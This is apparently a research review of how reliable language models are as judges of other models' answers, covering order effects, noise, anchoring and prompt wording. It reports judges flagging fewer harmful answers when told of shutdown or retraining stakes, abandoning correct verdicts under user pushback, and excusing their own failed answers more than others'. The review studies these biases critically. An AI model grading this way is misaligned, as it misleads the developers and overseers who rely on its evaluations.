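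### Do the criteria shift?

Feng and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to situational preference, meaning that a judge uses different criteria for different answers to the same question. To test this, they had a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to all 15 pairs. This cut instability by 16.1% and the violation score by 11.0% on the hard set, which they take as proof of "extreme situational preferences".

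The experiment shows that a fixed rubric helps, but it provides much less evidence about why judges are inconsistent without one. Most of the inconsistency remained with the rubric. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell by those percentages, its instability would drop from 0.250 to 0.210 and its violation score from 4.08 to 3.63.

Shifting criteria also poorly explain most of the inconsistency, which comes from unstable pairs, where the verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, these pairs alone force 3.75 of the 4.08 changes. Across the thirteen judges, their share on the hard set is 89% to 98%. A judge that picked its criteria to suit the pair should pick the same ones in either order, unless the answer it reads first sets the criteria. Shifting criteria should mainly cause contradictions between pairs, which make up only the small remainder.

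The fixed rubric doesn't seem to have reduced that remainder. Instability fell by a larger percentage than the violation score, and for any of the thirteen judges this would mean the remainder grew. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would rise from 0.33 to about 0.48.

I wouldn't conclude from this that the rubric made the judge less coherent.

When a model's preference between two items changes with the order in which they are shown, a ranking can usually place either item higher and fit the verdicts equally well. Such a pair therefore rarely forms part of a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Once the rubric makes the model's verdict on the pair consistent, that verdict can contradict its verdicts on other pairs. Strong order effects can therefore hide contradictions between pairs, so finding few remaining contradictions doesn't prove that the model applies a stable standard.

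The experiment could also understate the role of shifting criteria, because a judge with a fixed list can still weigh the criteria differently from pair to pair. But writing a rubric also makes the judge think about the question before it reads the answers, which might help even if the criteria never shifted. A useful control would be a judge that writes a new rubric for every pair. If that helped just as much, the benefit would come from the preparation and not from holding the criteria fixed. The tester would have to allow for chance differences between drafts, which were large for the coding rubrics.

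### Position and near-ties

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the causes. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges from 2024 and 2025 compared the summaries in both orders. At first, the longer summary won about 74% of the time. Zarei and colleagues therefore had the models revise their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, and the figure fell to 57%.

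When length was controlled and judges couldn't declare a tie, the verdict changed with the order of the summaries on 24% to 53% of pairs. The direction of the bias depended on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second in both orders on 1%. When the article came after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. It's hard to see how a change in the criteria for a good summary could produce that pattern.

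Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better. The evidence for this is indirect. Unstable pairs were barely more alike in meaning than stable ones (0.876 against 0.868 on a standard similarity measure), but two summaries can differ in content and still be equally good. The jump in instability from SAGE's easy set to its hard set fits this explanation, but it also fits shifting criteria, because a small change in how a judge weights its criteria can reverse a close contest.

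If close calls are the problem, letting the judge declare a tie ought to help. On its own, it mostly didn't. Disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight combinations, largely because judges now often named a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other. (SAGE counts this the same as a full reversal, though it is a milder fault.)

The tie option worked much better when the judge assessed four criteria separately and wrote an analysis of each summary first. Compared with judging each criterion without a tie option or a written analysis, disagreement fell by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations. Much of the added consistency came from ties. The judges declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner both times on only 9% to 29%.

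Disagreement also depended heavily on the criterion. Even with both aids, the median was 43% for informativeness and only 4% for fluency. Two summaries of equal length can keep different facts, and the judge has to decide which matter more.

### The same prompt, run again

Language models sometimes change their verdicts when given the same prompt again. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models as judges, each three times on identical prompts, and measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The usual threshold for good agreement is 0.8. When the judges checked summaries for factual errors, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. On the MT-Bench comparisons of chatbot conversations, the figures were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen3 gave the same verdict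 in all three runs on only 61.3% of those comparisons.

Randomness seems to play a smaller part in SAGE. Feng and colleagues ran 800 pairs 20 times each and found that a single verdict matched the usual one 97% of the time. Random errors at that rate would make only about 6% of otherwise stable pairs unstable, far below the 25% to 57% on the hard set. Changing the temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in a model's output, also had little effect on the two judges they tried. Qwen3 was clearly much noisier on MT-Bench, since a judge that matched its usual verdict 97% of the time would agree with itself in all three runs on more than 90% of comparisons. How much of a judge's inconsistency is random therefore has to be measured for each judge and task.

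A majority vote over the three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. This is more than the LifeSearch judge gained, presumably because these judges made more random errors. Turning sampling off, so that a judge gives the same output every time, didn't help. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than it normally varies between runs, though Haldar and Hockenmaier say that turning sampling off hurts accuracy. A judge with sampling turned off looks perfectly consistent, but it may be repeating a verdict that could easily have gone the other way.

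### Circles that remain

To remove the effect of order, Zarei and colleagues looked for circles only in sets of three summaries where the judge chose the same winner of each pair in both orders. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a circle. Choosing winners at random would give 25%, since two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are circles. This is good evidence that the judges' stable verdicts follow a ranking. However, only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets passed the filter, depending on the judge and layout, and these were presumably easier to judge.

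In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges of news summaries had average violation rates of 0.8% to 4.1%, but the violations were concentrated in a few documents. The ranking for a particular document can therefore be unreliable even when the average rate is low. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports circular preferences in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

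The strongest evidence against a single ranking comes from a study that didn't involve grading answers. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each model compared each pair many times, in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

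Repeating each comparison allows a stricter test than counting circles. Suppose a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking plus independent random noise, it should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that the models broke this rule more often than chance would allow, even with the wording and order fixed. For example, when GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also found that models' moral choices often couldn't be placed on a single scale.

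Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several internally consistent rankings and picks one at random for each comparison. This account often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings needed depended on the subject. For Gemma 4 31B, it was one for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes.

A standard can vary in this way, but this differs from situational preference because the ranking changes by chance, not in response to the answers. The models also needed several rankings for some factual questions, where the criterion can't change. One small DeepSeek model ranked Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Part of what looks like a shifting standard may therefore be unreliable knowledge of the facts.

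### The human baseline

Feng and colleagues also gave 50 of the questions to 20 graduate students. The students' instability was 0.145 on the easy set and 0.332 on the hard set, with violation scores of 2.24 and 6.52. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored better than the students on both measures.

But the students' figures aren't directly comparable with the models', because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The students' figures therefore measure how much people disagree with one another, while the models' figures measure how much each model disagrees with itself. On the hard set, the students' violation score exceeds the minimum of 15 × 0.332 = 4.98 by about 1.5. This is a larger excess than for any of the thirteen models, as one would expect if students with different tastes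 judged different pairs.

The result does support the narrower point that one person's verdict on two close answers is a poor reference for testing a judge. Whether individual people are more consistent than models is a separate question. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that existing benchmarks lack the data to answer it, because they don't include repeated ratings of the same item by the same person.

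### Reasoning, panels and debates

Feng and colleagues tried several ways to make judges more consistent. In one, they ran GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Consistency improved as effort rose, though they describe the gain as minor.

Having judges explain themselves before giving a verdict had mixed effects. On the easy set, ten of the thirteen judges became less stable without an explanation. On the hard set, seven became less stable and six became more stable. Qwen3-30B's score worsened from 0.413 to 0.649, while DeepSeek-V3's improved from 0.467 to 0.349. Feng and colleagues say that weaker models need the explanation and stronger ones can do without it, but GPT-4o-mini, one of the weakest judges on the hard set, also improved without one.

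Five of the six models given extra training on examples of judging were more stable on the hard set than the models they were built from. The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, whose instability rose from 0.687 to 0.757. Feng and colleagues blame its training data, in which they found some very strange scores. In one example, a correct answer of "no" got 2 out of 10, while a string of unrelated questions got 4.

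Panels, in which several models judge separately and the tester combines their verdicts, helped a little. A panel of three strong models had an instability of 0.245 on the hard set, against 0.250 for its best member. For a panel of three weaker models, the figures were 0.400 and 0.415. The gain of "up to 15%" that Feng and colleagues highlight comes from the weaker panel's violation score on the easy set. A panel can average out errors that its members make independently, but not a bias they share. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates how reliable each judge's comparisons are and gives less weight to poor judges.

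Feng and colleagues tested debate using ChatEval, in which several copies of one model take on roles, such as critic and scientist, and discuss the answers before deciding. On both sets, both models judged less stably after debate than when simply asked to explain their verdicts. On the hard set, the instability of Qwen3-4B rose from 0.386 to 0.651 with debate. Qwen3-30B scored 0.518 with debate, compared with 0.649 when it gave verdicts without explanations and 0.413 when it explained them.

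The transcripts suggest that this happens because debaters can mislead one another. In one debate, the first speaker wrongly claimed that no evidence linked the Chicxulub asteroid impact to tektites, a kind of natural glass. The others accepted this, and the wrong answer won. Panel members can't mislead one another this way because they never see each other's reasoning.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

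Feng and colleagues also tested whether pointwise scores agree with pairwise comparisons. They had each judge score every answer twice, then checked whether the answer with the higher average score also won the direct comparison. Scores and comparisons matched on 78% of easy pairs and 42% of hard ones for GPT-5-Chat, and on 69% and 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ties could explain the rates below 50% without the two methods often picking opposite winners, because two close answers can easily get the same score, and a tie doesn't match a win in the comparison. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the term "pairwise–pointwise gap" for cases where the judge names a clear winner but gives the two answers nearly equal scores.

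Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, attribute conflicts between a judge's scores and its pairwise comparisons to coarse scales. On a five-point scale, a judge can give a 4 to two answers that differ noticeably in quality. They count a conflict whenever the scores and the comparison disagree, including when only one of them is a tie. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 23.32% of pairs were in conflict.

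Wang and colleagues' remedy uses the probabilities that the judge gives to every possible score, instead of only the score it outputs. Suppose the judge gives two answers a 60% chance of a 4 each, but gives one a 40% chance of a 5 and the other a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. They also have the judge score out of 100, then convert the average back to the original scale. Together, these changes reduced conflicts to 14.89%. G-Eval, an older method that also uses the probabilities, got 15.77%, so most of the gain came from using them.

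When a language model compares two answers, the usual practice is to have it judge the pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. TrustJudge instead adds up each answer's probability of being better across the two orders. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, and a 40% chance when B comes first, the usual rule records a tie. The totals are 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B, so TrustJudge picks A. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of five-answer sets containing a contradiction fell from 15.22% to 4.40%. With GPT-4o, it fell from 24.33% to 6.01%.

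Part of this improvement comes from the method seldom declaring ties. Wang and colleagues found that most of the contradictions involved ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while C beats A. A judge with a fixed standard can produce this pattern if, for example, it rates A, B and C at 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8 and calls any difference below 0.5 a tie. SAGE also counts this pattern as a violation. Avoiding ties therefore reduces contradictions whether or not the method's choices are any better. Agreement with the human-checked verdicts did rise, but for Llama 3.1 70B only from 80.42% to 81.61%.

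TrustJudge picks a winner in close calls, while the method of Zarei and colleagues allows a tie. A developer who has to rank every answer needs a winner, and adding up the results from both orders at least cancels much of the position bias. But the winner may lead by a margin too small to mean anything. TrustJudge has a tolerance setting that turns such narrow wins into ties, and Wang and colleagues recommend setting it slightly above zero.

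## Changing the circumstances while the answer stays the same

Swapping the order of two answers is one case of a more general test. A tester has a judge grade a fixed set of answers, changes one circumstance that doesn't affect their quality, and has the judge grade them again. Since the answers are identical, any change in the verdicts beyond the judge's usual random variation comes from the changed circumstance.

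To measure that noise, the tester has to rerun the original prompt and count how many verdicts change. The two prompts should also differ only in the circumstance being tested. If one contains an extra sentence about consequences, the other needs one about something neutral.

The tester can measure the net shift in the pass rate, which shows whether the judge became stricter or more lenient, and the number of verdicts that flipped, which shows how reliable a single verdict is. Suppose a judge passes 50 of 100 answers, and after the change it fails ten that it had passed and passes ten that it had failed. The pass rate is the same, but a fifth of the verdicts have flipped.

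The tester still needs edits that should change the verdict, to catch a judge that never changes it. Chen and colleagues add that a good result on those edits means nothing unless the judge also keeps its verdict after harmless ones, because a judge that changes its verdict after any edit would also do well.

### Telling the judge what is at stake

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta and colleagues applied the test to stated consequences. They kept 1,520 answers of four kinds fixed: good answers, subtly harmful or misleading ones, refusals, and openly harmful ones. Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) marked every answer as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline instructions mentioned no consequences. Each of the other three sets stated one consequence: the graded model would be retrained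 if it scored low, permanently shut down if it scored low, or released to a very large number of users if it scored high.

The judges mostly flagged fewer answers as unsafe when the instructions mentioned consequences. The largest drop that Gupta and colleagues highlight is 9.8 percentage points, for DeepSeek-R1 on the subtly harmful answers in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The judge flagged 33.1% of these answers in the baseline condition and 23.3% when told that high scores would bring release. The paper's full tables contain a larger drop of 12.5 points, for DeepSeek-V3 on 80 flawed answers to ordinary questions. Averaged over the two safety benchmarks, the drop was between 2.2 and 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the consequence.

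The evidence for a general lean towards leniency is weaker than it looks. Gupta and colleagues base this claim on 58 of 72 comparisons in which flagged answers either fell or didn't change, but a lack of change isn't evidence of leniency. Their tables show 46 falls, 10 comparisons with no change and 16 rises, so the first two add up to 56, not 58.

The comparisons also aren't independent, because the three consequence conditions share a baseline. If a judge flagged unusually many answers in the baseline run, all three comparisons would show a fall. Averaging over the three conditions leaves 24 comparisons, of which 17 show a fall, five a rise and two no change. A split this uneven would still occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But the pattern comes almost entirely from HarmBench, which had 11 falls and no rises. WildGuard, the other safety benchmark, had six falls and five rises.

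The study also lacks a neutral control. Each consequence condition adds text to the instructions and the baseline adds none, so perhaps any remark about the importance of the evaluation would have the same effect. This would help explain why the prospect of release made the judges about as lenient as the threat of shutdown, even though a judge that reasoned about the consequences should have become stricter before a public release.

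DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning for signs that the judge had considered the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading the reasoning can't reveal the influence of the consequences. However, they searched for a list of words and phrases, which would miss a remark phrased differently. Finding no matches at all is also suspicious, because the list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up now and then in reasoning about harmful answers, whatever the instructions said. The search should be tested on text known to contain the listed words before anyone relies on this result.

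### Separating the threshold from discrimination

If a judge flags fewer harmful answers, signal detection theory can show whether its threshold moved or its discrimination got worse, as long as the tester also knows how often it flags good answers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and F is the share of good answers that it flags. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, measures how well the judge tells harmful answers from good ones, and it is zero if the judge flags both equally often. The threshold for flagging is c. A judge with a higher c is more lenient because it needs more evidence of harm before it flags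 an answer.

In the baseline condition on HarmBench, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 96.0% of openly harmful answers and 10.0% of good ones. Since z(0.96) is 1.75 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is 1.75 + 1.28 = 3.03 and c is −½ × (1.75 − 1.28), or about −0.23. When high scores would bring release, it flagged 92.0% and 7.3%. The z values are now 1.41 and −1.45, so d′ is 2.86 and c is +0.02. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gives a different picture:

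| Judge and condition | Harmful answers flagged | Good answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, baseline | 96.0% | 10.0% | 3.03 | −0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, release | 92.0% | 7.3% | 2.86 | +0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3, baseline | 86.7% | 14.0% | 2.19 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3, release | 81.3% | 15.4% | 1.91 | +0.06 |

"Leniency" describes Qwen's change fairly well but DeepSeek-V3's poorly. Qwen flagged fewer harmful answers and fewer good ones, so its threshold moved, while its discrimination fell only slightly. DeepSeek-V3 flagged fewer harmful answers but slightly more good ones. Its threshold barely moved, and most of the change was a loss of discrimination.

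Qwen's whole shift, however, comes from only six harmful answers and four good ones, out of 150 of each kind. If the two conditions were separate samples, the standard error would be about 0.3 for the change in d′ and 0.16 for the change in c. Both conditions used the same answers, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller, but the fall in Qwen's d′ could still easily be chance. The formulas also assume that the evidence of harm is normally distributed with equal variance for both kinds of answer.

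Dong and colleagues studied a related decision, whether a model should act at all, and found that models with similar accuracy can behave in opposite ways. On one tool-use benchmark, two models had nearly equal balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but one rarely called the tool even when it should have and the other called it most of the time. They also found that an apparent threshold can be a preference for a particular word. When they reversed the questions so that "no" meant "act", they found that four of 16 models had looked cautious mainly because they favoured the answer "no". A tester can check a judge in the same way, by asking in one run whether each answer is safe and in another whether it is unsafe.

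Some circumstances should change the threshold. If a judge looking for machine-written texts learns that they make up nine in ten of the batch, it should need less evidence to label any one text as machine-written. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared models with an ideal judge that adjusts by the right amount. Base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, adjusted too little, and most of the trained versions adjusted too much.

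A badly placed threshold can also hide real ability. In pilot work, Laubrock had four commercial models label short chat messages as human or machine-written. With each of five prompts, every model identified at most 16% of the machine-written messages. Yet the confidence ratings from one model, Claude Opus 4.6, separated the two kinds of message with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90. For this reason, Chen and colleagues ask every judge for a graded score and apply the threshold themselves, so that they can compare judges that are equally steady under harmless edits.

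*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that temperature, the setting for randomness, changes discrimination as well as the threshold.

### Showing the judge an earlier score

Systems that revise a draft several times often leave the previous grade in the prompt. People tend to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen, even if it is random, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in eight judges that scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the first condition, the judge received only the task, the text and the rubric. The second also described the text as a revision. The third added an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark. They called the judges 192,000 times in total.

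Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first, but by very different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell by only 0.03. The share of passing grades fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. Scores for code reviews fell the least, by an average of 0.05 points across judges, compared with roughly 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

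It is unclear whether this is anchoring. If it were, a lower earlier score should lower the new score more. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave average scores of 5.00 in the first condition, 4.80 in the second and 4.36 in the third, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The judge seems to have responded to the text having failed before, regardless of the margin. But on a summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, so the number did matter there. As Kapetanovic and colleagues point out, the third condition also changed more than the score, and a fair control would include an irrelevant number in the same place.

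If a competent grader had failed a previous draft, that would be weak evidence about the new one, and the judges couldn't know that the earlier scores were random. But a developer who grades a draft five times wants five separate opinions, and judges that can see the previous grade don't provide them. All 20 texts were of moderate to good quality, so the study can't show whether the judges also became worse at telling good texts from bad.

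A second experiment used 441 real marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 gave the right label for 21.6% of these when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. On the other 219 messages, Kapetanovic and colleagues showed it a wrong label on purpose, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

An instruction to ignore earlier grades removed the drop in accuracy on those 219 messages, where GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with and without the wrong label. It did not reduce the drop in the summary's score, which was 0.46 points with the instruction and 0.43 without. Asking the judge to reason step by step increased that drop to 0.63. The reliable remedy is to leave the earlier grade out of the prompt.

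### Disagreement from a user

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a preprint from Meta, introduced the Wiggle Framework to measure how often a model keeps its verdict after facing an objection. Nine models were tested on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a reply was unsafe, a sentence was toxic or a machine had written a text. Each task used either a two-way verdict or a five-point scale.

The framework first measures a noise floor, which is how often a model's verdict changes when the prompt is repeated, meaningless characters are added or the order of two arguments is swapped. It ranged from 2% to 9% across models. After a single scripted objection, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 26%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%, only slightly above its noise floor. A low noise floor didn't predict stability under challenge. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest, at 2%, but changed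 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure.

The abstract's range of 25% to 71% for scripted pushback matches the results for the strongest of four scripted objections on the two-way tasks, over ten rounds and averaged across the nine models. On the five-point tasks, the same objection changed 19% to 66% of verdicts, and the three milder ones changed 2% to 47%.

Five-point verdicts seem more stable at first than two-way ones. After one objection, two-way verdicts flipped 14% to 32% of the time, depending on the objection, and five-point verdicts flipped 0.5% to 22% of the time. Part of this gap exists because a five-point verdict normally had to move by at least two points to be counted as a flip, so a change from 4 to 3 didn't count. After ten rounds the gap was narrower, with flip rates of 24% to 44% for two-way verdicts and 10% to 40% for five-point ones. Judges using the five-point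 scale seem to have changed their verdicts gradually.

Under scripted pushback, 56% to 63% of the judges' changes moved away from the correct label. At 60%, every 100 changes would turn 60 right verdicts wrong and 40 wrong ones right, leaving 20 fewer correct verdicts. A change isn't always a fault, since the user may have spotted a real mistake, but if the judges had been weighing the objections on their merits, most changes should have been corrections.

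The safer conclusion is that the judges were little better than random at telling which of their verdicts deserved to change, not that pushback works especially well against correct verdicts. A judge that started out right on 60% of two-way verdicts and then flipped at random would also make 60% of its changes in the wrong direction, because flipping a correct verdict always makes it wrong. The items were difficult, so a starting accuracy near 60% is plausible.

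Most of the verdicts that changed were close calls. The best predictor of a change was how evenly the nine models had split before any objection (average rank correlation of 0.59), ahead of how often a model changed its own verdict on reruns (0.42). Because the researchers picked borderline items, the rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use. On an unselected sample from one task, the rates under scripted pushback were 5 to 13 percentage points lower. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether people would change their verdicts less often.

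### Wording, prompt design and choice of model

Most judges never argue with a user, but every judge has a prompt, and somebody has to choose its wording. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made three trivial changes to judging prompts: a few typing errors, some extra line breaks, and synonyms for five words. They analysed the scores with item response theory, which exam designers use to separate the ability of the students from the difficulty of the questions. The chance that a text gets a score of at least k is

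P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

where θ is the quality of the text, α is how sharply the judge distinguishes better texts from worse ones, and βₖ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or more. Every version of the prompt has its own α and its own set of βs, but a text has the same θ under all of them. This does for a scale with several points what d′ and c do for a two-way verdict.

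Choi and colleagues measured consistency by how much quality varies among texts with the same score, and how much that variation differs between versions of the prompt. They accepted a difference of up to 10%, but none of the seven judges met this standard on every criterion. GPT-4o's difference was about 5% for the relevance of summaries and 29% for their coherence. Judgments of images were much less consistent, with differences from 16% to 132%. More detailed instructions usually reduced the difference. GPT-4o's fell from 52% to 16% when it judged how engaging a dialogue was.

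This measure could miss a simple change in leniency. If a typing error made a judge raise all its thresholds by the same amount, the βs would show the shift and many texts would lose a point, but the spread of quality within each score might hardly change.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff made larger changes in their comparison of 60 judges of exam answers. They counted how often a verdict changed when they varied one design choice and kept the others fixed:

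| Design choice varied | Verdicts changed, all 600 answers | Verdicts changed, 47 ambiguous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.1% | 36.5% |
| Amount of detail in the prompt | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 13.5% |

Reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency, so the 2.0% of verdicts that changed with it may be mostly noise. Prompt detail changed only slightly more verdicts, but those changes tended to be towards strictness. Wrongly accepted answers fell from 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. An average judge made only about 21 errors in 600, so if the total was similar for both prompts, the number of wrongly accepted answers fell from about 17 to about 11.

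The choice of model mattered most. On answers that nearly all the judges agreed about, Gemini 3.7 Flash's only mistakes were wrongly accepting answers, which GPT-5.5 never did. A developer who switches judge models halfway through a project may therefore change the threshold for accepting answers without noticing, because the accuracy figures will look much the same.

The rating scale can matter too. In a separate task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same ten models rate the toxicity of sentences on four different scales, then converted all the ratings to a scale from 1 to 7. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points. A scale from −3 to 3 tended to inflate the ratings, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Most judges were still close to the human ratings, with an average deviation of 0.11 points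 across the toxicity and sentiment tasks.

### Personas

Some judges stay consistent under changes that look more drastic. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested models small enough to run on a single graphics card. It gave the judges six personas, which are instructions to adopt a role or attitude, such as being strict, being lenient or putting safety first. Each judge marked 64,824 solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions as correct or incorrect.

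When the judges gave one-word verdicts, Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed between 89.32% and 89.40% across all six personas, and Phi-4's stayed between 89.33% and 89.88%. Weaker judges' accuracy varied more. The lenient persona cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%. The strict persona cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when the judge reasoned at length first, but by less than 1.5 points when it gave one-word verdicts.

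Laddha and colleagues report only accuracy, which can stay the same while a judge's threshold changes. If a persona made the judge reject a few more wrong solutions and equally many more right ones, its accuracy wouldn't change. For Qwen3-14B, these two effects would have to cancel almost exactly under all six personas, which is unlikely, so its threshold probably didn't change.

The task may have made this easier. The judges could see the correct answer and mostly had to check whether the solution matched it, so an attitude could make little difference to the grade. An instruction to be lenient can affect grades more when the judge is grading an essay. If the developer gives that instruction, it is a legitimate request to lower the threshold, and a judge whose grades stayed the same would be failing to follow it.

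## Comparing how a model grades its own answers and other models' answers

A judge's grade shouldn't depend on who wrote the answer either. This is harder to test than the effect of a stated threat or an earlier score, because a tester can't change an answer's real author while keeping the answer the same. If a model gives its own answers higher grades on average than other models' answers, that doesn't prove bias, because its own answers may be better.

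In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered medical questions and then each ranked all eight answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones. This alone does not show extreme self-preference, because the other seven judges also ranked Opus's answers about second on average. Qwen3.8-27B placed its own answer above only 18.8% of the competing ones, but the other judges ranked its answers even lower.

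Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured how misleading the simple comparison can be. Judges from four older open model families compared answers from all four in pairs. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 16.0 percentage points more support than it gave other families' answers, while the Yi judge's gap was −0.4 points. But Qwen had written the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, and across the four families the gap correlated with answer quality at 0.95. Awuni and colleagues then compared the support each family's answers got from that family's judge with the support the same answers got from the other judges. By this measure, Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 points.

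### A formula for self-preference

Changing the judge while keeping the answer fixed removes differences in quality, but it can't show which judge is right. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria with known correct verdicts and looked only at the ones an answer had failed. Their measure is a ratio:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failed criteria that the judge marks as met) / (average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that the judge marks as met)

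A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A model can't raise its ratio just by writing better answers, because criteria it really met don't count. General leniency doesn't raise it either, because it affects both shares. "Unrelated" excludes models from the judge's own family, which the judge might also favour.

For example, Qwen3-235B failed 65 criteria on one benchmark. When it judged its own answers, it marked 52 of those criteria (80.0%) as met. It also marked as met 61.7% of the criteria that unrelated models had failed. It was therefore 30% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the answer was its own (80.0 / 61.7 = 1.30).

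The ratio should be read together with the two shares, as these results from the same study show:

| Judge and benchmark | Own failures marked as met | Others' failures marked as met | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, IFEval | 98.6% | 95.8% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-235B, IFEval | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 |
| GPT-5, IFEval | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
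| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, HealthBench | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5, HealthBench | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 |

Gemma 3 4B passes almost every answer, so its ratio on IFEval couldn't exceed 1.04 however much it favoured its own. GPT-5 almost never passes another model's faulty code, so its ratio is very large even if it passes only a modest share of its own faulty code.

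### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues tested twelve judges from five model families. They used IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as "no commas". They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and turned each of 5,685 tests into a criterion. The judge received one criterion at a time and marked whether the answer met it.

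On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so after accounting for sampling error. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on only 32 failed criteria, with a confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53. LiveCodeBench gives much stronger evidence that an objective criterion alone doesn't prevent self-preference. Eight judges had ratios clearly above 1, and six were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass their own failed answers than those of unrelated models.

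GPT-5's ratio of 20 may partly reflect its programming skill, because a strong programmer's remaining mistakes are subtle and any judge might miss them. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to excuse its own failure than the other model's, depending on the model. This controls for the difficulty of the test, but one program's failure can still be less obvious than the other's.

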